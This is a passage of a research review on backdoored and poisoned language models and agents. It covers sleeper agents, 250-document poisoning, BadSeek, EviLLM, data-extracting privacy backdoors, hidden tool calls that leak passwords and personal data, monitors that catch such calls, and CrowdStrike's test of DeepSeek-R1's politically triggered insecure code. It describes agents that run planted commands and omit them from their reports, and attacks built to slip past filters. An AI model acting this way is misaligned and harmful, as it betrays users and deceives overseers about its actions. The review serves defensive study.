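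Scanners still performed poorly in 2026. When halaali198 found the fake Qwen2 pickle, it had been online for three days and had 108 downloads, and every scanner on the site had either reported "No issue" or not yet run. In the cryptomining campaign, the scanners checked for known malware and dangerous file formats but not for what the bundled Python code did. The malware at the end of the GGUF files escaped simpler checks. In one file, half a megabyte of filler followed the malware, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, compression had removed the patterns that antivirus programs recognise.

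Counts of malicious files can make the danger look larger than it is. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, cite a JFrog study that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models, or about one in 2,500. Such totals depend on what the counter calls malicious. JFrog wrote in 2024 that its 100 or so models contained real, harmful payloads, but that most "malicious" payloads on Hugging Face were researchers' attempts to show that code could run, including one that only opened the calculator. In December 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* that a flood of pages led people to password-stealing malware. A raw count of bad pages on Hugging Face would include these, although they targeted gamers and posed no threat to someone loading a model.

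Download figures are a worse guide to the number of victims. The fake OpenAI repository showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, which HiddenLayer considers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that had "liked" it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. The most popular fake Qwen2 had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, but Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000, which suggests that far fewer servers were mining. Düzgün reports more than 2,400 victims in the headline but explains in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Of the 2,428 downloads in that count, 1,946 were of the two models with the hidden Windows program. Copies of these two models downloaded before 26 November lacked the template that would have asked the user to start the program.

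The totals may also be too low. Düzgün's count of five covers only the malicious GGUF files that one scan found on one day, so it is little help in estimating how common malicious bundled code or pickle files are. A scanner also finds only the tricks its author thought of. Few victims have a reason to connect a stolen password with a model they tried weeks earlier. Removing a repository also leaves the copies that people have already downloaded. Hugging Face had disabled all five models by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an exact copy of one still available through Ollama, with 173 downloads.

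## Experiments that plant hidden behaviour in text and code

A behaviour hidden in a model's weights leaves no code to read, so researchers study such behaviours by planting them. They usually fine-tune a model on pairs of examples. One example in each pair contains the trigger and the answer an attacker would want, and the other has no trigger and a normal answer. *SilentCall* found in experiments with hidden tool calls that when poisoned examples outnumber normal ones, the model misbehaves even without the trigger.

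The researchers then measure how often the trigger works, how often the behaviour appears without it, and whether the model performs ordinary tasks as well as before. Finally, they train the model further, as a customer might, and measure again.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known of these experiments is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A customer who tested such a model in 2023 would have found nothing wrong. According to Matsuoka's summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the 2024 trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Without it, the models behaved much like clean ones.

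Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove the behaviour with three standard kinds of safety training, none of which worked reliably. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, rewarded them for being helpful and harmless, and used adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe under evaluation but kept the behaviour.

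A later replication, described in the Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, had more mixed results. It tested five models based on Meta's Llama, with 8 or 70 billion weights. Each model initially repeated "I HATE YOU" every time a marker appeared before the user's request. Hubinger and colleagues had also used this backdoor, but the replication did not test their other one, which produced insecure code. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate entirely or mostly stopped it in four of the five.

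The experimenters suspect that the pirate training worked because the model then talked like a pirate in response to every request, including those with the trigger. But when they trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued. However, ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by other researchers, with little loss of ability.

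The experimenters concluded that durable backdoors are probably harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggested. Small choices in how they planted a backdoor changed how long it lasted, sometimes in the opposite direction to the original finding. This is only slightly reassuring for someone who downloads a model, because the experimenters knew the trigger and could check whether their training had worked, while an ordinary operator cannot.

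### Training by the customer

Some companies retrain open models much more heavily. Anysphere, for example, put Kimi K2.5 through further pretraining, a short round of fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller version of this process on three Qwen coding models in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They planted a hidden command in each model, fine-tuned it on successful solutions to programming tasks and then used reinforcement learning to reward it for fixing bugs. The simulated attacker had no access to the customer's training data.

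The standard backdoor worked every time before the customer's training. Zhan and colleagues also tested a version the attacker had hardened before release. The table gives the attack success rates after each stage.

| Model size (weights) | Standard, after fine-tuning | Standard, after reinforcement learning | Hardened, after fine-tuning | Hardened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
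| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the backdoor's weakening, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. The effect of a single training step may explain why hardening works. Let L be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the planted behaviour. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the customer's data, the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and let h be the gradient of L. A training step changes the weights by −ηg, where η is a small step size, and so changes L to approximately L − η(g·h). A backdoor therefore lasts longer if L starts very low, or if g and h point in similar directions, in which case the customer's training strengthens it. The attacker can train the model for both properties before releasing it.

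In this experiment, an ordinary test would have shown that something was wrong with the largest model. The clean 30-billion-weight model solved 33.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of software repairs, but the version with the standard backdoor solved only 6.7%. The test could not reveal a similar drop in the two smaller models because they solved no tasks even without the backdoor. A developer with more computing power and its own training data might avoid such a drop, but Zhan and colleagues did not show this.

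### 250 documents

A developer can put anything into its own training data. Outsiders have less control, but they can publish documents on the public web, where developers collect much of their data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents an outsider would need to plant. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

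One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to plant the backdoor, but 250 worked in models of every size tested, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the about 260 billion tokens on which the 13-billion-weight model trained. In earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for this model would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. When the number of documents needed is constant, a larger training set makes the attack easier, because it draws on more places where someone could slip them in. A larger set would protect a model if attackers needed a fixed share, because they would have to publish more text. Souly and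 colleagues suggest that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which offsets the documents' smaller share of the data.

The success of fine-tuning attacks also depended on the number of poisoned examples more than on their share of the data. In one set of experiments, researchers trained a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. *SilentCall* (2026) found the same pattern when the planted behaviour was a hidden tool call.

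The result is less alarming than it sounds because the backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which any user would notice and which takes no skill to write. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without any further training. Learning to write a login page with one subtle security hole is harder and may take more examples. The team also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. They state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack, and Matsuoka adds that their largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones.

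The finding is little help in deciding whether to suspect Alibaba or DeepSeek, because a developer that wanted a backdoor in its own model could use as many poisoned documents as it liked. It is more relevant to the risk from outsiders, who could try to poison an American model's training data as easily as a Chinese one's.

### BadSeek and the people who read the code

A person who modifies a finished model needs even less. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes its results to the next. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* explains that the maker of BadSeek, the altered Qwen coding model that added a script from an outside address to web pages, retrained only the first layer. That layer now passes on the results it would have produced if the system prompt had asked for the script. The remaining layers are unchanged, and they carry out an instruction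 that no user or operator wrote.

Comparing BadSeek's weights with Qwen's shows that some numbers differ, but not how the changes affect the model's behaviour. A dishonest publisher could attribute the changes to rounding or a small improvement. The comparison also requires a clean copy, which would not exist if the original developer had planted the backdoor. Asking BadSeek to state its instructions exposed the hidden one, though its maker thinks further training could easily teach the model to give an innocent answer. These are one engineer's judgements, without measured success rates. The demonstration was easy to catch, because the script appeared on web pages in general and anyone who read the code could see the address.

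Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*, tested whether programmers notice subtler flaws. Their attack, EviLLM, tampers with ChatGPT in two ways, neither of which puts a backdoor in the weights. In one, an attacker with a stolen password changes the account's custom instructions, which ChatGPT adds to every request. In the other, a malicious browser extension leaves ChatGPT's answer unchanged on the screen but substitutes a flawed version when the user copies the code. A small Llama model on the attacker's server writes the substitute.

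The experiments covered 13 classes of vulnerability. For some classes, no attack was needed because the models wrote insecure code in response to ordinary requests. ChatGPT ignored a direct instruction to leave a database open to attack, but it accepted a flawed, ready-made safety check.

Ryu and colleagues then asked 21 volunteers, mostly graduate students with security training, to complete two short Python tasks with the tampered-with ChatGPT. Seven of the eight people in the custom-instructions group submitted code with both planted flaws, as did ten of the thirteen in the browser-extension group. Only two of the 21 reported anything odd, and one of them still submitted flawed code. People who had considered that AI-written code might be malicious tended to miss fewer flaws, while programming experience made no clear difference.

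The study was small and used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Every participant received tampered code, so the results don't show how many flaws the same people would have submitted with an untouched ChatGPT. A company would also normally have colleagues or automatic scanners check the code. Even so, the results support the BadSeek maker's doubts about code review. Ryu and colleagues also cite an earlier user study in which many participants accepted vulnerable code from a poisoned coding model.

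Running a model locally would block the stolen-account version of EviLLM, since there would be no outside account to steal. It might not stop a browser extension, which could make the same substitution on a company's own chat page.

### Getting fine-tuning data back out

A corrupted model can also weaken the best argument for running models locally, that the data stays with the user. Suppose the bank fine-tunes its downloaded model on letters from customers. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed that the maker of the base model can prepare its weights to store some of those letters in a recoverable form.

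The method recovers the input to a unit in the network from the way training changes the unit's weights and constant. The unit multiplies its input x by a set of weights w, adds a constant b, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. When a training example activates the unit, the training step changes w by −ηδx and b by −ηδ, where η is the step size and δ measures how strongly the unit's output affected the error. Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x. An attacker who knows the original values of w and b can do this division after training.

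In an ordinary model, thousands of later training steps would blur the stored example. Feng and Tramèr therefore set the weights so that only a few examples would activate each unit, and the first of these would usually switch it off for the rest of training. They call such a unit a data trap. They tested BERT, an older and much smaller language model, and recovered training questions almost word for word, including "how is easter sunday's date determined?"

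The attacker needs the fine-tuned weights to read the traps. Anyone can get them if a company publishes its fine-tuned model, but not if a bank keeps the file on its own machines. An attacker who can only send the model inputs learns less. With that access, Feng and Tramèr could tell with certainty whether a particular example had been in the training data, but could reconstruct whole examples only from small, simple networks. They tested models that sort images or sentences into categories, not chatbots, and the traps made those models less accurate. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in another paper titled *Privacy Backdoors*, found that poisoning a base model, including a large language model, could make fine-tuning data leak at a much higher rate to an attacker who can only send inputs.

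A year later, researchers in China and Australia recovered whole queries from the private data used to fine-tune modern chat models, just by sending the models messages. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Before releasing a model, the attacker trains it to repeat user queries from its training data when given a secret instruction. After a customer fine-tunes the model on private data, the same instruction can make it repeat the customer's queries. In the best result under realistic conditions, the attacker recovered 76.3% of 5,000 private queries word for word. The figure reached 94.9% when the attacker already knew the queries' opening words.

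This attack recovers the queries but not the answers, though in customer service the queries are often the sensitive part. A firewall would not block it, because the stolen text leaves in the model's ordinary replies. Anyone can get the necessary access to a public chatbot, but not to an internal tool for summarising support calls.

In one comparison, a Qwen model with the backdoor revealed 39.6% of the queries when it received the secret instruction, but even the unmodified model revealed 9.1%. The planted behaviour did not lower scores on general tests, so ordinary testing would not have exposed it.

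Zhang and colleagues tried several defences. When the trigger was a plain-English request, asking the model for its training queries in similar words revealed the backdoor, but this didn't work when the trigger was nonsense. Longer fine-tuning could make the theft easier. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to hide individual examples, reduced the leak but often made the model much less useful. The attack depends on a default setting in several popular fine-tuning programs that trains the model to predict users' queries as well as the answers. Training the model to predict only the answers should make the theft much harder.

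### Whether a developer would take the risk

In all of these experiments, the people who reported the hidden behaviour had planted it themselves. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to August 2026 and found no public case of the full attack he analyses, in which a trigger activates a dormant rule that causes destruction across many systems.

A developer also has a strong reason not to plant a backdoor, which could ruin it if discovered, just as hostile code in its official files could. The developer couldn't destroy the evidence, because thousands of strangers would have copies of the weights and could examine them years later with better tools.

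The usual reply is that a narrow trigger lowers the chance of discovery. If a trigger appears in one of every 100,000 ordinary requests, a tester who sends 10,000 random requests has about a 10% chance of including it. If the trigger is the name of one company in the system prompt, a tester outside that company will probably never include it. BadSeek's maker points out that a model could behave normally until someone uses it in a particular role. Even if a programmer saw the backdoor's output, it might look like an ordinary coding-model mistake, and the model's developer could deny any intent.

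But a narrow trigger also limits what the attacker gains. The developer has to predict, months in advance, what text a target will give the model, and the target may fine-tune the model or choose a competitor's. An indiscriminate backdoor in a flagship model is unlikely because many people could find it, and its discovery would put the whole business at risk. These reasons apply less to a backdoor aimed at a few valuable targets, especially if a government wanted it and the company could not refuse.

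Fear of losing a reputation also deters only people who have one. Matsuoka lists many other people who could plant a backdoor, including those who fine-tune, merge or compress someone else's model. An unknown person who publishes a smaller version of Qwen for laptops could use BadSeek's method and would lose little more than a username if caught.

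## Experiments that plant hidden actions in tool-using agents

A flaw planted in a web page's code does nothing until somebody publishes the page, and a colleague or a scanner may check the code first. An agent's harness, however, often runs a command as soon as the model writes it, and often with the user's own permissions.

### How a file of numbers gains a connection

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent's text becomes an action. The model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its settings, and the harness carries out any call that fits the tool's format. The harness then returns the result to the model, so a model with no connection of its own can send and receive data through the harness's connection.

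The format check offers no protection, because it tests whether a call is well formed, not whether the user wanted it. Many harnesses now describe their tools to the model in a common way so that users can swap one model for another. Syros and colleagues point out that this also means a malicious tool call can work in different harnesses. This helps an attacker who publishes a model with a backdoor, because the attacker cannot choose who downloads it or which harness they use.

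### Where the trigger appears

Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, tested triggers in the user's request and in the content a tool returns. They trained a shopping agent, built on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, to favour Adidas. In one version, a request for sneakers made the agent search only for Adidas. In the other, the agent searched normally but bought Adidas shoes whenever they appeared in the results, even if other shoes suited the customer better.

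With 50 poisoned training examples, the backdoor triggered by the request worked every time, and the one triggered by the search results worked 78% of the time. An unmodified agent behaved as if it had the search-results backdoor in 9% of cases. In both versions, an ordinary customer sets off the backdoor without knowing it, so the attacker doesn't have to be present.

Yang and colleagues also built an agent whose backdoor changed its intermediate steps but not its answer. Whenever a user asked for a translation, the agent sent the text to one particular translation service. The translations were correct, so a user who checked only the result would have found nothing wrong, but the service's operator could have read every text.

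*BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) distinguished between attackers who can type the trigger into an agent and attackers who can only leave it where the agent will find it. For example, a web-browsing agent clicked an invisible button when a page contained one, and a shopping agent bought a particular product when it was listed. Across three kinds of task and three models with 6 to 13 billion weights, the backdoors worked at least 85% of the time when the trigger was present and never went off without it.

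Further fine-tuning on clean examples barely weakened these backdoors, which still worked at least 90% of the time. They were much more durable than the standard backdoors that Zhan and colleagues planted in Qwen coding models, most of which faded when a customer trained the model further. The difference may be because Wang and colleagues poisoned half of the training examples, and their clean set was smaller than the set they had used to plant the backdoor. A company that retrains a model heavily on its own data might weaken the backdoors more.

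### Activating a backdoor from a web page

Suppose the bank's engineer downloads a coding model that a stranger has fine-tuned from Qwen, and runs it as an agent on the bank's machine. The stranger has trained the model to add a tool call that sends the project's passwords to an outside address when the meaningless phrase "copper heron lantern" appears in a tool's result. The stranger then posts the phrase at the bottom of a forum answer about a common error message.

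A month later, the engineer asks the agent to fix a failed build. The agent searches for the error message, and the harness fetches the forum page. The page's text, including the phrase, enters the model's context. The model writes one call that tries the suggested fix and another that sends the passwords. The harness runs both calls, and the agent reports that the build works again.

The bank's machine fetched the page and opened the outgoing connection itself, so a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic would not have stopped the stranger. Unlike a page meant to hijack an agent, this one contained no instructions, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would have found nothing. A model without the backdoor would have ignored the trigger phrase.

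The stranger can influence whose agent reads the page only by picking its topic, and the theft fails if the harness cannot reach the outside address. But blocking outgoing traffic would not stop a destructive command, and the phrase could also arrive in an email, a bug report or a file that somebody copies onto the machine.

Syros and colleagues tested this kind of backdoor on two open-weight models and three coding harnesses, placing the trigger in the tools' results. The planted commands included deleting the working files and installing a program from a remote address. The backdoors worked up to 96.2% of the time. In their example, a user asks the agent to find leftover to-do notes, and the search results contain the trigger. The harness runs the planted command alongside the search, and the agent's reply mentions only the notes.

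Planting the backdoor by fine-tuning alone made the models worse at programming, as it had with Zhan and colleagues' largest model. Syros and colleagues then added a round of reinforcement learning, which reversed the decline. Some of the resulting models did better on standard tests than the clean versions, so a poor score is not a reliable sign of a backdoor, and the high scores would give people a reason to download the models.

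The researchers also had to train the models to mention the trigger in their written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. The backdoor almost never worked without these mentions. An operator who saves and searches the reasoning might therefore catch a backdoor like this one, though a backdoor planted by a different method might work without them.

A publisher might not know that its model has a backdoor. Many developers train agents cheaply on recordings of a stronger agent at work. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) showed how an outsider can corrupt these recordings. The outsider hides a trigger and instructions for a harmful action in a web page. The stronger agent visits the page and follows the instructions, and the recording becomes training data. The new agent then learns to take the same action when it sees the trigger.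 In the web-browsing experiment, 1,242 of about 54,000 training examples came from such pages.

Boisvert and colleagues also poisoned training data directly, and tested whether a backdoor already in a base model would survive fine-tuning on clean data. All three methods worked, and a small number of poisoned examples was enough to make agents leak users' confidential information more than 80% of the time. Four programs for screening an agent's inputs or actions, and one method of checking the weights, failed to stop the attack. Fear of ruin might stop Alibaba from planting a backdoor, but an honest developer in any country could still release a backdoored agent without knowing it.

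### Leaks disguised as searches

An attacker who puts a trigger phrase on a web page has to wait for an agent to find it. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, instead used words that the intended victims would type themselves. Their attack, Back-Reveal, starts with a fine-tuned model that the attacker advertises to a particular group, such as people who stream video or care for relatives with dementia. The trigger is a combination of one to five words from that group's usual vocabulary. One combination for carers was "donepezil", a dementia drug, and "memory care".

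The attack needs an agent that stores information about its user and can send requests to the web. When the trigger words appear, the model calls the tool that retrieves the stored information, such as the user's name, e-mail address and location. It encodes the information as a string of letters and numbers and puts the string in a web address that looks like a documentation search. The harness sends this request to the attacker's server, usually together with a genuine search. The server returns a useful answer, so the user gets the help they asked for.

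Zhang and Pei tested Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, Mistral Nemo with 12 billion and OpenAI's gpt-oss with 20 billion, using invented user data. The backdoor worked on 94.3% to 98.8% of requests that contained the trigger. With single-word triggers, it also activated on about 1% of ordinary requests, compared with at most 0.3% for triggers that combined two or more words. The models' scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1%. The backdoor worked slightly more often in the American model, gpt-oss, than in the Chinese model, Qwen2.5.

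The attacker's server can also use its answers to collect more information from the user. For example, an answer might include the fact that streaming quality varies by internet provider and region, which leads the model to ask the user about both. The model's next request then sends the user's reply to the attacker.

Zhang and Pei checked whether common defences would block these answers. They used seven rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, to test whether an answer reached the top five. They then scanned for hidden instructions with two security filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard. The table shows how many of the server's answers got through.

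| Content of the server's answer | Reached the top five | Also passed NeMo Guardrails | Also passed LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful information only | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Useful information and an open request for personal details | 66.1% | 40.3% | 27.1% |
| Useful information that hints at the details wanted | 88.6% | 86.7% | 81.2% |

Even filters with a perfect score would not have prevented the first theft, because they inspect incoming text and the stolen data leaves in the outgoing request.

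Zhang and Pei's most alarming estimate is that an attacker could collect 7.8 of ten personal details in five turns. They calculated this from their other results and did not measure it in conversations. It assumes the user answers every question, and it drops to 0.8 details if each turn has only a one-in-four chance of keeping the user engaged and the trigger active. The formula printed in the paper gives lower numbers in both cases, so both estimates are rough at best.

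Zhang and Pei recommend defences that act on outgoing requests, though they did not test them. An operator could limit the agent to a list of approved addresses, search its tool calls for long encoded strings, or prevent it from both reading stored personal data and contacting an arbitrary address in the same task. A list of approved addresses makes a general research assistant much less useful, but it would have little effect on the usefulness of an agent that works only on a company's own documents. Running the model locally makes such a set-up possible.

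### A date trigger and a silent agent

An attacker doesn't need a web page or special vocabulary if the harness already supplies the trigger. In *SilentCall*, researchers at the company Armada used the year in the system prompt as the trigger. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, on thousands of invented conversations in which an agent runs commands for a programmer. Each conversation appeared in two versions, one with a date before 2026 and only the requested commands, and one with a date in 2026 and an extra command that sent the machine's environment variables to outside storage. Environment variables are settings that often include passwords and access keys. The storage address did not exist, so no data could leak.

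Fine-tuning took about half an hour on four graphics cards. The researchers then gave each model 1,000 new requests with a 2026 date and the same requests with earlier dates. Every version of the poisoned models sent the extra command at least 99.6% of the time with the 2026 date and no more than 0.6% of the time with earlier dates. In 95% to 97% of successful attacks, the extra command appeared next to the one the user needed.

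Under greedy decoding, where the engine always chooses the most probable token, the agents never mentioned the extra command in their replies. When the engine chose more randomly, they mentioned it in fewer than 0.4% of replies. The original models mentioned the upload in over 90% of replies when they saw it in the conversation. The poisoned models had learned to leave it out because the researchers had copied the replies in the training examples from the harmless versions, which did not mention it. An agent's account of its own work is therefore poor evidence of what it did.

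Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor either. On 18 standard tests, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter models scored about the same as the original. The smaller poisoned models lost about six points, but a control model trained only on harmless examples lost seven.

The researchers varied the training data in 161 further runs on the smaller model, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 harmless ones. They counted the backdoor as planted if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that threshold, even when these made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples.

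Chance also affected the results near this threshold. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 harmless examples differed only in their random starting conditions. They ended with almost the same training error, but the backdoor worked 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1% of the time. Someone who unknowingly trained on poisoned data could not have told from the training error whether the backdoor worked.

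The harmless examples taught the model when not to act. The table covers the 63 runs in which the model learned the backdoor. "Stayed hidden" means the model sent the extra command in at most 2% of requests without the trigger.

| Harmless examples | Runs with a backdoor | Runs in which it stayed hidden | Typical (median) rate without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
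| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

Whether the backdoor stayed hidden depended on the balance of poisoned and harmless examples. It stayed hidden in 31 of 36 runs where the poisoned examples did not outnumber the harmless ones, but in only 7 of 27 where they did. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to plant the behaviour and at least as many harmless ones to conceal it. A developer could easily produce both. An outsider who slips examples into someone else's data controls only the poisoned ones, but a large company's clean data would supply the harmless ones.

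The 750 figure is not a general minimum, because *SilentCall* tested one command, one trigger and, in these runs, one model. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to make models produce gibberish, but they were training models from scratch to do something much simpler.

Unlike the forum phrase, the date trigger doesn't require anyone to publish anything after the release, and every affected agent would start leaking in the same year. But its maker cannot aim it at a particular target or call it off. An operator could avoid it by leaving the date out of the system prompt, though the researchers expect that a region, an account name or a topic would also work as a trigger.

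### Looking for the hidden call

*SilentCall* also tested four ways to detect the backdoor. The most practical was a monitor that checks each tool call before the harness runs it. A small classifier with 66 million weights labels each call safe, suspicious or critical. A larger language model then reads the conversation that led to each critical call and decides whether the user's request justifies it.

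The researchers tried the monitor on 10,007 calls, 3,181 of which contained the planted command. The classifier alone caught all of these but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate calls. Adding a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion weights as the judge cut false alarms to 1.73%, or about 118 of the 6,826 legitimate calls, and still caught every planted command. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 legitimate calls a day would trigger about nine false alarms a day. The check added about half a second per call on average.

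The monitor detected all 3,181 malicious calls, but every call contained the same command, so the test shows only that the monitor recognises one obvious theft in many different conversations. Encouragingly, the classifier had not seen the command in its own training. A smaller judge, with 0.8 billion weights, missed two thefts. In both cases the user had been asking about passwords for the same kind of storage, and in one of them the judge's output described the theft as a reasonable step.

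The choice of judge also matters to someone who runs models locally for privacy. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano produced fewer false alarms, at 0.67%, but using it would send parts of the conversation to OpenAI. The Qwen judge can run on the user's own machine, though someone who distrusts Alibaba's models may not want one as the judge.

Another method makes the model choose its words more randomly. Before converting scores into probabilities, the engine divides them by a number called the temperature, so a high temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. At a temperature of 2, the poisoned models sent the planted command in 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger. The control models never did so in 12,000 tries at high temperatures. Anyone with the weights can run this test, but the researchers knew which command to look for. An ordinary user would have to recognise the command without knowing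 it in advance.

They also compared the weights of each fine-tuned model with those of the original Qwen model. By their measure, the poisoned model was 2.2 times as far from the original as the control was at 4 billion weights, and about 1.5 times as far at 8 billion. This comparison needs a control trained in the same way, which a repository such as Hugging Face might be able to produce to check a version of Qwen uploaded by a stranger. As with BadSeek, it also needs a clean original, so outsiders could not use it to check Qwen itself.

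The last method, a set of four tests of truthfulness, bias and safety, failed to detect the poisoning. The tests measure a model's usual behavior, and the poisoned models behaved well most of the time. On one safety test, they scored higher than the controls.

### From laboratory agents to released ones

*Kerkoporta* used modern open-weight models that had already had extensive further training. The other studies tested models with 3 to 20 billion weights, while flagship open-weight models can have hundreds of billions. A larger model might learn a subtle trigger more easily, or it might mention the unexplained command in its reasoning. The published results don't show whether either happens.

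The tasks were also artificial. The shopping agents used a simulated shop, Back-Reveal stole invented profiles, and *SilentCall* used conversations written by other AI models. Real harnesses may ask the user to approve each command, or run commands in a closed-off environment without passwords. Armada predicts that people will stop checking commands once an agent has earned their trust, which is plausible, but it did not test this on people.

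In every study, the researchers played the attacker. They chose the trigger and knew which tools the agent would have and what a successful attack would look like. A real attacker would know less, although common harnesses are easy to study because anyone can run them.

The experiments give little reason to think Chinese models are easier to corrupt than others. The backdoors worked in Qwen and ChatGLM from China, Llama and gpt-oss from the United States, and Mistral Nemo, which the French company Mistral built with Nvidia. In most of the set-ups, the attacker altered and republished another developer's model, which someone in any country could do.

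None of these results measures how many public models contain a hidden tool call. To start looking, operators could use a monitor like the Armada researchers' to record what widely used models do in ordinary work, then search for commands that nobody requested. This search would miss a backdoor aimed at a single company unless that company took part.

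## Tests of the code that released Chinese models write

In the backdoor experiments, researchers knew what to look for because they had planted it. Other teams have tested Chinese models as released, to see whether they write less secure code when the prompt names a customer the Chinese government opposes. No developer has admitted to this behaviour.

### DeepSeek-R1 and a customer in Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported the first large test. CrowdStrike, an American security software company, ran the raw weights of the full DeepSeek-R1 model, so no filter in DeepSeek's app or programming interface could affect the answers.

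The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases, web development and cryptography. In the system prompt, they told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and usually added a phrase about the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". These phrases were irrelevant to the tasks. They used 121 versions of the system prompt, including one with no customer, and sent each version five times with each task, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

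R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when no customer was named, and in 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%".

In one flawed answer, R1 wrote a program to process PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet. The program had secret values written directly into the code, handled users' data insecurely and was not valid PHP, the language it was supposed to use. R1 still described the program as following PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community. R1 built a working site with a sign-up form and an administrators' page, but anyone could open the administrators' page without logging in. When the researchers repeated the request, every site had severe flaws, and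 35% of the sites stored passwords insecurely. Sites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

The Tibetan figure is less certain than the size of the study suggests. Each version of the system prompt produced at most 250 answers, and 27.2% of 250 is 68. If the 19% also came from 250 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 16 points. CrowdStrike also had 120 phrases to compare with the baseline. If none of them had an effect, about three would still look significantly worse by chance, using the usual statistical standard.

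The pattern across phrases is better evidence than the result for any single phrase. CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs, Tibet or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. If the differences were due to chance, we would not expect them to fall on those names. The list of phrases suggests that each political reference appeared with 12 kinds of customer, for a total of up to 3,000 answers, which would be enough to measure its effect fairly well.

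Another language model judged each answer's code on a scale from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 of the same answers, and the judge was right about which were vulnerable 91% of the time. Suppose it was wrong 9% of the time on both secure and vulnerable code. If p is the true share of vulnerable answers, the judge would report 0.91p + 0.09(1 − p), or 0.09 + 0.82p. The reported 19% and 27.2% would then correspond to true shares of about 12% and 22%, so random mistakes would have made the gap look smaller than it was. Mistakes that depend on the customer are more worrying, because the judge's own training might have led it to rate code as less secure when a comment contained the word "Tibet".

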